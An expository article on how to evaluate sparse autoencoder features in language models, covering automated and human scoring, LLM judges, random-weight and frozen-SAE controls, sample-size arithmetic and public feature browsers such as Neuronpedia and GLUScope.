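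Some features score poorly because they are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. One feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation scored 0.6 on detection because the text that activates it has no simple description. A low score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no clear function.

People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted texts, on a scale from 1 to 4, to check the scores against human judgement. The correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. With 81 descriptions, the 95% intervals are about 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection. Both scores are therefore related to human opinion, but these results don't establish which is better. The tasks also differed, because the human raters gave opinions while the language model's answers were marked right or wrong.

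### Tests that need no description

A low detection score can come from an unclear feature, a poor description or a poor scoring model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, rule out the second cause by testing features without descriptions. In their intruder test, the rater sees five short texts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it and have their active tokens highlighted. The intruder activates other features and has random tokens highlighted. A rater who guesses would be right 20% of the time.

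They did the human trials themselves, on 105 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. Their average accuracy was 64%, and 78% when the activating texts came from the top decile. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so weak activations were not just noise.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.83 (95% interval about 0.76 to 0.88). The human sample is large enough to support using the model to rank features from these SAEs. It gives less support for using the model's accuracy as an absolute measure, because people usually did better. Paulo and Belrose find people's better performance reassuring, since it suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

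The evidence is weaker for other raters and other SAEs. Two people rated 40 of the same features, with only three to five trials per feature. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Both people worked on the study, so it is unclear how well outsiders would do. Paulo and Belrose also tested SAEs from larger models, including Gemma 2 9B, but compared the automated scores only with one another.

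The human trials also allow a stricter check of the older tests. Across the 105 features, human accuracy at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. The gap is too large to attribute to chance and suggests that fuzzing is a better substitute for this human test. However, fuzzing and the human test share a format, since both show highlighted tokens.

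Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if people can tell activating from non-activating examples, which is a weaker standard than monosemanticity. For example, a feature might respond equally often to tennis and tax law, and a rater might recognise both. If the four activating texts all concern one subject, or split two and two, the intruder is obvious. If they split three and one, the single text looks as odd as the intruder, and the rater has to guess between them. Overall, the rater would be right 75% of the time, which is above the average for real features.

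The design could also miss a change in a feature's meaning between strong and weak activations. All four activating texts in a trial come from the same decile, so a feature that activated strongly on tennis and weakly on tax law could still get a perfect score.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength, using a variant of the test in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If the meaning is the same at every strength, raters should do no better than chance at finding the odd text. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the others came from the highest. When most of the texts had weak activations, the model never did meaningfully better than chance. The 51% is evidence that many features change meaning with activation strength, though the change could be from a central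 example to a loosely related one.

They also tried a score that takes less compute because it needs no large language model. A small embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers, which are compared to measure how similar the texts are. A feature scores well if a new activating text is more similar to the feature's other activating texts than to non-activating ones, and a new non-activating text is more similar to the non-activating ones. These scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.42, rising to 0.78 after extra training on about 300 features that had already done well on detection and fuzzing. Anyone using the method on a very different kind of SAE should check it against human raters again.

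### Language models as blind judges

Language models can also give subjective ratings as blind judges. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o saw the 15 top-activating texts for each feature and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the texts shared a theme. The average rating was 3.59 for the standard SAE, 3.72 for the larger version of the new design and 2.83 for the smaller one.

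With 25 features per design, the 95% interval for the smaller version runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 points worse than the standard SAE, so the judges probably found its features less clear. For the larger version, the interval runs from 0.4 points worse to 0.7 points better. Each judge rated every feature three times, but repeated ratings by the same model don't make up for a small sample of features.

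The paper reports no human ratings to compare with these scores. The judges were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.74, but two language models can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is not a substitute for a human check. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the scores of four capable models mostly correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.90, and with human scores at 0.76 to 0.83. Part of that gap arises because there were fewer human trials, which makes the human scores noisier.

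In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combine tests that have correct answers with a judge's opinion. They built an agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps, to describe what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model being studied more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on text about cats and promote words like "cute".

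One way to test a description of what activates a feature is to have a language model write a set of texts that should activate the feature and a set of near misses that should not, then run both sets through the model that contains the feature. Across 250 features, an average of 94% of the first set activated the feature and 93% of the near misses did not. Using near misses makes the test stricter than using random texts, although a language model still decides what counts as a near miss.

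A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rates the connection between what activates a feature and what it promotes from 1 to 5, with no answer key to check against. A rating of at least 4 is a pass. The agent also revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds, using the scores as feedback. The share of features that passed every test rose from 8% to 80%. Some of that gain could be luck, since a description with a 20% chance of passing each round would have about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent rounds.

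Two researchers therefore checked the descriptions of 40 features without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. One researcher's pass decisions matched the judge's on 38 features (95% Wilson interval 83% to 99%), and the other's matched on 37 (80% to 97%). The researchers agreed with each other on 37 features, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

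This is good evidence that the judge's ratings of the connection are not arbitrary, but it is less convincing support for pass rates across all 250 features. Liu and colleagues chose the 40 to include low, middle and high scores, which may have produced more clear-cut cases than a random sample would. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rated the connections without seeing the original scores and agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 80% of pass decisions. The sample is also too small to check the judge separately in each of the five layers. The reported comparison with people doesn't cover the score for what a feature promotes, which also depends on a language model's judgement.

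### How large a human check needs to be

The number of features that humans check should depend on the claim. If the claim is that one SAE design is more interpretable than another, the main danger is that the judge is more lenient towards one of them. If the judge and a human rater disagree on about 10% of pass decisions, estimating the difference in leniency to within 10 percentage points would take about 77 human-checked features from each design, and estimating it to within 5 points would take about 307.

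Researchers who report an interpretability rate can use the human check to correct the automated figure. Suppose an automated judge passes 80% of 5,000 random features. In a random subset of 100, the judge passes 78 and a person passes 70. The judge's rate was 8 points too high in the subset, so the corrected rate for the full sample is 72%.

If the judge and the person disagreed on 12 of the 100 features, the 95% margin for the corrected rate is about 7 points. The human ratings alone would give 70% with a margin of about 9 points. The 5,000 automated ratings therefore improve the precision only slightly, and another 50,000 would barely help. To narrow the margin much further, the researchers would need more human ratings or a judge that agrees with people more often.

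## Control ratings from neurons, random directions and untrained networks

A study can sample features at random, have people rate them blind and find that 80% are interpretable, without showing that the network learned anything those features describe. The features may reflect patterns in the text itself. For example, the token "file" recurs often, and even an untrained network can distinguish it from other tokens if it gives each token its own vector. An SAE can then learn a "file" feature, which raters will judge interpretable. Random sampling and blind rating can show that the typical feature is easy to describe, but researchers also need a control, a comparison set rated in the same way, to find out whether the features reflect what the network learned.

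Suppose raters pass 80 of 100 random features from a trained network, then judge 100 features from a copy of the network with random weights. The same 80% means something different depending on the control:

| Control rate | Difference in points | 95% interval | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 60 to 80 | Training makes clear features far more common |
| 50% | 30 | 17 to 43 | Training helps, but many features would be clear without it |
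| 78% | 2 | −9 to 13 | The 80% is no evidence that the network learned anything |

The clear features in the trained network may be quite different from those in the random one, so we can't conclude from the ratings in the middle row that 30% of the features depend on training and the other 50% don't.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Neurons from the same layer | The layer was already this easy to interpret without an SAE |
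| Random directions in the same layer | Any direction would look as meaningful |
| Descriptions assigned to the wrong features | The judge gives high scores to any description |
| An SAE with some parts fixed at random | The SAE did not need to learn those parts |
| An SAE trained on a network with random weights | Patterns in the text and the network's design are enough |
| An SAE trained on a network that receives noise instead of text | The SAE and the scoring method produce high scores from anything |

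Most of the blind studies described earlier compared features with neurons, or one SAE design with another. Outscoring neurons shows that an SAE is useful, but neurons are often easy to outscore, and the comparison doesn't show whether the patterns raters see come from the network or from the text. Random directions can be a harder test, and in the BERT study they looked just as meaningful as neurons.

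A control is most informative when it differs from what it checks in only one respect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a language model design that keeps only the strongest neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each model, then took a detection test with 20 new texts per neuron. Its accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

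The paper compares this with two ordinary models. One predicts text equally well and scored 0.605. The other is as wide as the sparse model and scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the sparse model's higher score. The paper calls the gain over the 0.605 model a 43% improvement, but the sparse model scored 0.366 above chance and the ordinary model only 0.105 above, a ratio of about 3.5. All three models were trained, so the comparison doesn't show what a sparse model with random weights would have scored.

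### The network with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues made a network with random weights by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer model. This kept the same weight values, so any difference between the two networks would come from how training had arranged them. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network and looked through its features.

Many of the features activated on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. The researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text alone.

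This check was informal. Bricken and colleagues do not report how many features were of each kind, and they knew the features came from a shuffled network when they tried to interpret them. They published the features, so readers can judge for themselves.

They also have an argument that doesn't depend on ratings. An SAE is not trained on its features' effects on the model's output, so if a feature that activates on base64 strings also makes base64 tokens more likely to come next, the text alone can't explain the match, and the later weights must be using that direction. To test this more widely, they gave a language model each feature's description and asked whether particular tokens were among those the feature promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. This is better evidence about the network than a high score for what activates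 a feature, though the descriptions still don't predict the effects of many features.

Bricken and colleagues also found many single-token features in the trained model when the dictionary was small, so these features alone don't show that a network is untrained. They think that one feature for the letter P, for example, represented many features that respond to P in different contexts, and that these separate in a larger dictionary. A comparison of trained and random networks should therefore use dictionaries of the same size.

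### Random weights in larger models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, ran the same kind of control on a much larger scale. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several layers of each. They compared five versions of every model:

- The ordinary trained model.
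- A model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.
- A model randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) and the matching weights at the output.
- The model as it was before its first training step.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

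The noise version is the lower baseline. It has trained weights, but its input contains no text, so the researchers expected its automated scores to be at chance.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and took the fuzzing and detection tests. The score on each test is the AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5.

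The scores for the trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the scores for the noise version. Heap and colleagues plot the scores but give no table of values, so it is hard to say how close they were. If the scores of individual features had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two samples of 100 would have a 95% margin of about 0.04, and a small advantage for trained models could easily go unnoticed. The version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describes the scores as similar "in many settings".

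Scores rose with model size in both the random and the trained models. Without the random models for comparison, readers might have taken the rise as a sign that larger models learn clearer concepts.

The automated scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs with only four features active on each token. These SAEs reproduced the layer's activations clearly less well than the full-sized ones, but their features had similar interpretability scores.

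One possible explanation is that random weights preserve patterns already present in the input. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set. We can write this as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how strongly each is present, with mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE may still find the pattern. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small experiments with artificial data and word vectors, random layers seemed to make the patterns sparser, which would help an SAE. Heap and colleagues leave open how much this explains their results for language models.

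### Why single-token features score well

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the results, one commenter argued that they are better evidence about the scoring than about SAEs, because random networks still produce single-token features. These are the easiest kind to explain, since "activates on this token" is a complete description that a language model can easily apply. The commenter noted that the paper's own examples from a random network were all single-token features, and that Anthropic had already run a random-weights control in 2023. In another comment, a participant offered to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models.

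The printed examples support the reply. Heap and colleagues show three features from each of the three random versions of Pythia-6.9B. In its strongest examples, each of these nine features activates on a single repeated token, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "Stark". One of the three features from the trained model does the same. Nine features are a small sample, but if they are representative, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of such features in the random networks is 70% to 100%. This evidence is limited because each feature has only three examples, all from the top of its activation range.

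However, the language model did not always find the simple rule. For example, it described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Automated descriptions of single-token features may not be good, even though the features themselves may be easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues had suspected that the random networks' features were simpler, and proposed a way to measure it. For each feature, they take the strongest examples and work out the share pₜ of the total activation that falls on each distinct token t. They then calculate the entropy

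H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Plotting entropy against fuzzing scores for Pythia-6.9B separated the versions clearly:

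| Version of the model | Entropy and automated scores |
|---|---|
| Noise instead of text | High entropy and low scores |
| Random weights | Scores fall as entropy rises |
| Trained | A weaker link, with some features high on both |

The most interesting features activate on many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. The random networks' averages were similar to the trained network's mainly because averages don't distinguish these features from others. The 2026 version states that high average scores don't prove SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but it doesn't claim that they learn nothing extra. Little disagreement remains between the paper and its critics on this point.

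Entropy is a rough measure of abstractness. It is highest for the noise version, whose features mean nothing, so it is only useful alongside a score for how well the description fits. It can also underrate how abstract a feature is. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one of their larger dictionaries that respond mainly to the token "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. A feature like this has an entropy near 0, even though it depends on the surrounding text and the network may have had to learn it.

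Most reports would be better if they counted single-token features separately. Suppose raters examine 100 features from each of two networks, one trained and one random, and judge 80 clear in each. If 20 of the trained network's clear features and 75 of the random network's respond to a single token, the trained network has 60 clear features of other kinds and the random one has five. Training has made a large difference that the overall rates don't show. A high control rate therefore makes the overall rate poor evidence of learning, but the trained network may still have learned something.

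### SAEs with random parts

A different control keeps the trained network and randomises the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it learns. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained three restricted versions:

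- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder is free to learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only the directions and the thresholds for activation.

The main experiments compared SAEs with dictionaries of 73,728 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model, on four tests. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Editing swaps feature values between tokens, for instance to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris. The fourth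 test, automated interpretability, used 200 random live features from each SAE.

These are the results on the first three tests for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 features active on each token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

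On the interpretability test, the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs and conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The word "match" needs qualifying, because no single baseline comes closest to the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder is closest on probing, and the soft-frozen baseline is closest on editing. Adjusting for chance also widens some gaps. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen decoder retains about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder about 62%.

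The researchers repeated the comparisons with three random seeds, two SAE designs and three layers in two models. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. These counts include comparisons with weaker baselines as well as the best ones, but they show that trained SAEs usually have an advantage, though often a small one.

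The interpretability result depends heavily on which part of the SAE is random. The test concerns only when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn from a trained network. Its score of 0.88 therefore shows that a feature can have an easily described activation pattern without a freely learned direction, but not that random activation patterns are easy to describe. The SAE with a frozen encoder tests that more directly, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though in a dictionary this size that would still leave about 22,000 features to select examples from.

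The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A minimum similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction lets a feature turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to the starting one. Two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the features can turn a long way towards something the SAE has learned. Raising the minimum to 0.95 limits the similarity with an orthogonal direction to at most about 0.31, yet the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The results at 0.95 are stronger evidence for the paper's argument than those at 0.8.

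The editing test could hardly have shown a difference in some of the other layers. Its score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can get about half the maximum score. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. This supports the complaint about the test, but it also makes similar scores weak evidence that the SAEs are similar.

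Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAE features may carry meaning in groups, even if few do so individually. They test this in part by probing with five features at a time, and find the best frozen baselines 3% to 8% behind the trained SAEs. They also point out that researchers normally label and steer features one by one, so meaning that exists only in groups would not justify those uses.

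A further experiment used artificial data, where the correct features are known. The researchers created 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and mixed about 20 of them, on average, to make each data point. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though real networks may differ. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

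### Running a control

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, and running every test on all of them. They also recommend using several seeds where possible and reporting the gap on each test separately. The same approach works for networks with random weights, as long as researchers exclude dead features from every SAE by the same rules.

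A control rate also has sampling error, so rating 300 features and only ten controls wastes most of the effort. The problem is worse when each control is a whole model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests whether SAE features reveal quirks that researchers deliberately trained into language models. To estimate chance scores, it looked for each quirk in models trained to have a different one, which gave seven control scores for each threshold. It then fitted a curve to these scores and took the curve's 95th percentile as the "noise floor", but some of these floors were higher than all seven control scores, and others were lower than several of them.

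Seven controls are too few to set such a threshold without assuming the shape of the distribution of control scores. If a new model has no real effect and its score comes from that same distribution, it has a one in eight chance of beating all seven controls. Reducing that chance to one in 20 requires 19 controls.

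## Publishing a browsable database of every feature

A feature browser is a public website with a page of examples and statistics for each feature. It lets readers check some of the samples, ratings and controls that even a detailed paper may not let them check. It doesn't replace the other practices, because a page of top-activating examples is as misleading on a website as in a paper.

### What a reader can check

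Suppose a paper reports that 80% of its features are clear. A sceptical reader can pick 20 index numbers at random and rate those features in 40 minutes, at two minutes each. If the 80% figure is right, the sample will contain 11 or fewer clear features only about 1% of the time. A count of 11 would be a good reason to doubt the figure, unless the reader is stricter than the authors.

If a paper reports that 80% of its randomly sampled features pass, but a reader sampling the database finds that only about 55% do, the reader can look for the cause by rating the paper's sample by the same standard they used for their own. If only about 55% of those features pass too, the reader and the authors are applying different standards. If 80% pass, the authors' sample may have been unusually good, and a larger fresh sample would show whether it was.

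Readers can also look up a feature from a paper's figures to see its weaker activations and any similar features the authors didn't mention.

A list of activating texts doesn't include the cases that a feature misses, so readers who want to find them have to supply their own text. Some feature browsers run the model on whatever a reader types and list the features that activate. A reader who doubted the label "references to coffee" could type a sentence about a coffin to test the feature's specificity, then several about coffee to test its sensitivity.

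### What each entry needs

| Item | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Examples from the whole activation range, with each interval's share of activations | See what the feature usually activates on |
| Firing rate, with the size and source of the text collection | Tell rare features from common ones, and judge which features are really dead |
| Effects on the model's output | Compare what activates the feature with what it does |
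| A permanent identifier giving the model, layer, SAE and index number | Find the same feature again years later |
| The label's author, method and score | Decide how far to trust the label |
| A button that opens a random feature | Draw a sample without choosing it |
| Downloadable data for every feature | Draw a sample with a published seed, and calculate figures that the website doesn't show |

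Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights takes little computation and gives a list of the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. In a model with many layers, this list is only a rough guide to the feature's effects, because later layers can change them before they reach the output. Switching the feature off and recording how the predictions change is more reliable but takes more computation.

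A random button should draw from all live features, not just those with labels or high automated scores.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. Fifty examples of 60 tokens each make 3,000 tokens per feature, which take up 18 kilobytes at four bytes for each token ID and two for its activation. A dictionary of 4,096 features would take up about 74 megabytes, and the nearly 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest SAE about 210 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

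### From neuron viewers to feature catalogues

OpenAI Microscope, launched in 2020, displayed images for the neurons in several image-recognition networks. Neuroscope, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, shows the top-activating texts for every neuron in a range of language models. In *GLUScope*, a paper that introduces a newer browser, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) write that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models and offers little beyond those texts.

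When OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons in 2023, it warned that they were imperfect. According to Gerstner and Schütze, OpenAI's neuron viewer shows texts from several parts of the activation range, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%, so readers can compare GPT-4's explanation with ordinary activations as well as the strongest ones. The viewer also lists related neurons and the tokens most closely tied to each neuron's input and output weights.

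Bricken and colleagues published a browser with *Towards Monosemanticity* that shows activating examples and output effects for every feature in 90 dictionaries, although their detailed analysis concentrates on one dictionary. If they had released only that one, readers couldn't have told whether it was typical or the most interpretable of the 90.

A second view shows every feature active on each token of 25 texts, so features that activate often appear more. Readers can also see which tokens a feature does not activate on. A third view maps the 4,096 features of the main dictionary together with the 512 of a smaller one, placing similar features close together.

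The catalogue for *Scaling Monosemanticity* is less complete, but it offers 1,000 randomly selected features from each of the three SAEs.

A random sample of a thousand features is plenty for estimating an interpretability rate. If a reader rated all of them and found 80% clear, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But the sample is almost useless for finding a particular feature, because any given live feature in the largest SAE has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being included.

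It is unclear whether the random features were available from the start. One reader in a forum discussion recalled that, shortly after the release, clicking on a feature led only to a job advertisement. This is weak evidence that Anthropic added the random features later, because the broken link could have been a temporary fault. A dated list of changes on the website would have removed the doubt and helped readers work out what earlier critics could have seen.

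OpenAI released a similar browser in June 2024 for 16 million features from GPT-4. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted that its homepage highlighted some interesting features, but that an "I'm feeling lucky" button took visitors to a random one. This seems sensible, because new visitors can start with features that are easy to understand, and anyone who wants to know what the others look like can click the button.

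### Neuronpedia

Early browsers mostly accompanied a single paper or project. Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin introduced in 2023, collects SAEs from many research groups. Its *Llama3.1-8B* page, for example, covers SAEs from two groups, OpenMOSS and EleutherAI. Readers can jump to a feature by its index number, open a random one, search the labels, or enter text to find the features that activate on it. By 2026 Neuronpedia also offered data exports and an API.

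Each feature's address gives the model, the SAE and the index number. All three are needed because feature 1868 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 1868 in another. If researchers retrain an SAE and upload it under the old name, every published reference to its features will point to the wrong ones.

There are now far too many features for people to read. Paulo and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, would need tens of millions of descriptions. A similar collection for the largest Llama models could need hundreds of millions or even billions. Databases on this scale have to rely on labels written by language models.

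### Transluce's descriptions of every neuron

The research organisation Transluce built a database of this kind for neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. The procedure for each neuron has four steps:

1. Find the texts with the most positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative ones.
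2. Have a language model write 25 candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 of these texts.
3. Have a second model use each candidate to predict the neuron's activations on new texts, and calculate the correlation with the real ones.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation.

Describing each neuron cost about $0.046, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. At that price, describing 12 million SAE features would cost about $550,000.

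Writing several candidate descriptions makes a large difference. For one neuron, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". The worst, which sounds just as plausible, was that it responds to specific terms in technical information or official documents.

On a subset of neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and descriptions written by people scored 0.55. The automated descriptions had an advantage because the procedure had already picked the best of 25 candidates using the same kind of score. The result shows that the automated descriptions predict activations well under this test, but not that people would find them more accurate.

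The test also concentrates on strong activations. It scores each candidate description on the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly plus five random ones, so a description can score well without fitting the activations in between. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with a large effect on a behaviour sometimes activate below the range their descriptions cover. This matters because they built the database to help people trace a model's behaviour back to its neurons. They planned to extend the descriptions to weaker activations.

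### GLUScope and the activations that rankings miss

GLUScope, released in February 2026, deals with a different gap in the usual display. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two values, which Gerstner and Schütze call the gate and the in value:

activation = Swish(gate) × in, where Swish(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The activation is positive when the gate and in values are both positive or both negative. A gate of 3 and an in value of 1 give an activation of about 2.9, while a gate of −1 and an in value of −3 give about 0.8. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the activation is usually small when both values are negative. A browser that ranks texts by activation will rarely show these cases, even if they have a meaning of their own.

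Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron like this in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. On 17% of tokens both values were negative, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". None of these activations exceeded 1.58, whereas the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. When both values were positive, the strongest activations had no obvious pattern. A list of the top positive activations would therefore have made the neuron look meaningless.

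GLUScope shows how often each combination of signs occurs, along with 16 texts for each set of values. These are the most extreme texts within each combination, so the display doesn't cover the whole activation range, but it does show that one interpretable pattern accounts for only part of what the neuron does.

The website covers only a few selected neurons, on the grounds that nobody could look at all of them. But the main benefit of a complete browser is that readers can look up any neuron they choose. Generation time is a better reason for the limit. Each page takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate, so covering a model with as many neurons as Transluce described would take between 159 and 319 days on one machine.

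However, Gerstner and Schütze also released summary data on every neuron in the model, the 20 million tokens of text they used, and the code. Anyone can draw a random sample of neurons and generate the missing pages. They can also use the data to answer questions that browsing could not settle. Gerstner and Schütze used an earlier version of the data to compare neurons' weights with how often their gates are positive, and found a strong correlation. For a reader with some programming experience, GLUScope is easier to check than a complete website without downloads would be.

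### An audit of 22 safety features

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* includes an audit that shows how useful published features can be, and how much a partial release limits the conclusions. The critic wanted to know whether SAEs consistently find the same features. Anthropic had published lists of safety-related features from its smallest and largest SAEs. The critic took 22 features from the first list and looked for counterparts in the second. Four of the results were:

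| Feature in the smaller SAE | Counterpart in the larger SAE |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons or warfare | Biological weapons and viruses |
| Seeming harmless but being dangerous underneath | People fooling, tricking or deceiving others |
| Steps in building a nuclear weapon | None |
| Political revolution | None |

Only 7 of the 22 had a counterpart, which the critic took as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. If so, a particular SAE might by chance miss even a feature that would be extremely useful for safety.

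A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that a search of the full map of features would find counterparts for at least some of the others. Nobody outside Anthropic could run that search. The critic accepted that the lists might be incomplete but wondered how Anthropic had found the features, since some seemed to come in neat pairs.

The paper's search methods are a likely answer. Templeton and colleagues ran chosen prompts, examined the neighbours of features they already knew, and estimated which features affected particular outputs. Searching among neighbours could easily produce pairs. The lists also reflect where the researchers looked, so a feature could be in the larger SAE without being on its list.

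The effect on the audit is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of the 22 features that have a counterpart somewhere in the larger SAE, and q the chance that Anthropic's list includes a counterpart that exists. The expected share of matches is

r × q

The critic observed 7/22, or 32%. If the list is complete, q is 1 and the best estimate of r is 32%. If the list includes half of the counterparts, the estimate rises to 64%. If it includes only 32% of them, all 22 features could have counterparts. The critic can't tell from the audit which of these is true, so the audit is much weaker evidence of inconsistency than the critic suggests.

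Matching features by label adds more uncertainty. A stricter reader might reject the loose counterpart for the feature for seeming harmless but being dangerous. A more generous reader might match the nuclear weapon feature to the larger SAE's feature for terrorists or states acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which the critic had matched to a feature for the risk of terrorism.

Features can also split as SAEs grow. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Someone searching for a single counterpart may miss a concept that the larger SAE divides among several features.

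With complete data, a reader could run a much better audit. All three SAEs use the same layer of the same model, so their feature directions are comparable. For each of the 22 features, the reader could find the most similar directions in the larger SAE, then check whether those features activate on the same texts. The reader could also run the same search for 22 random features as a control, since a low match rate might apply to all features and not just those related to safety.

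### How browsers can mislead

Many visitors will look only at what a page shows first, so each feature's page should open with examples sampled from the whole activation range and offer the top-activating examples as an option.

Searching by label lets readers select examples just as authors do. Suppose someone searches for "deception" in a dictionary of 262,000 features, about the size of one on Neuronpedia. If 20 features respond to deception and one label in 1,000 mentions deception wrongly, the search will return about 282 features, 93% of them false matches. A reader could still pick five convincing ones and post them as proof that the model has a mechanism for lying. Anyone who reports search results should give the search term and the number of matches, and show a random sample of the matches.

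A search can also miss features whose labels are too general or use different words. One feature on Neuronpedia, from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has labels from three language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's label is "scientific texts". GPT-5's label describes specialised jargon, especially from molecular biology and epigenetics. o4-mini's label describes mentions of one protein complex, PRC2, and the chemical change it makes to DNA's packaging. A search for "epigenetics" would find only GPT-5's label.

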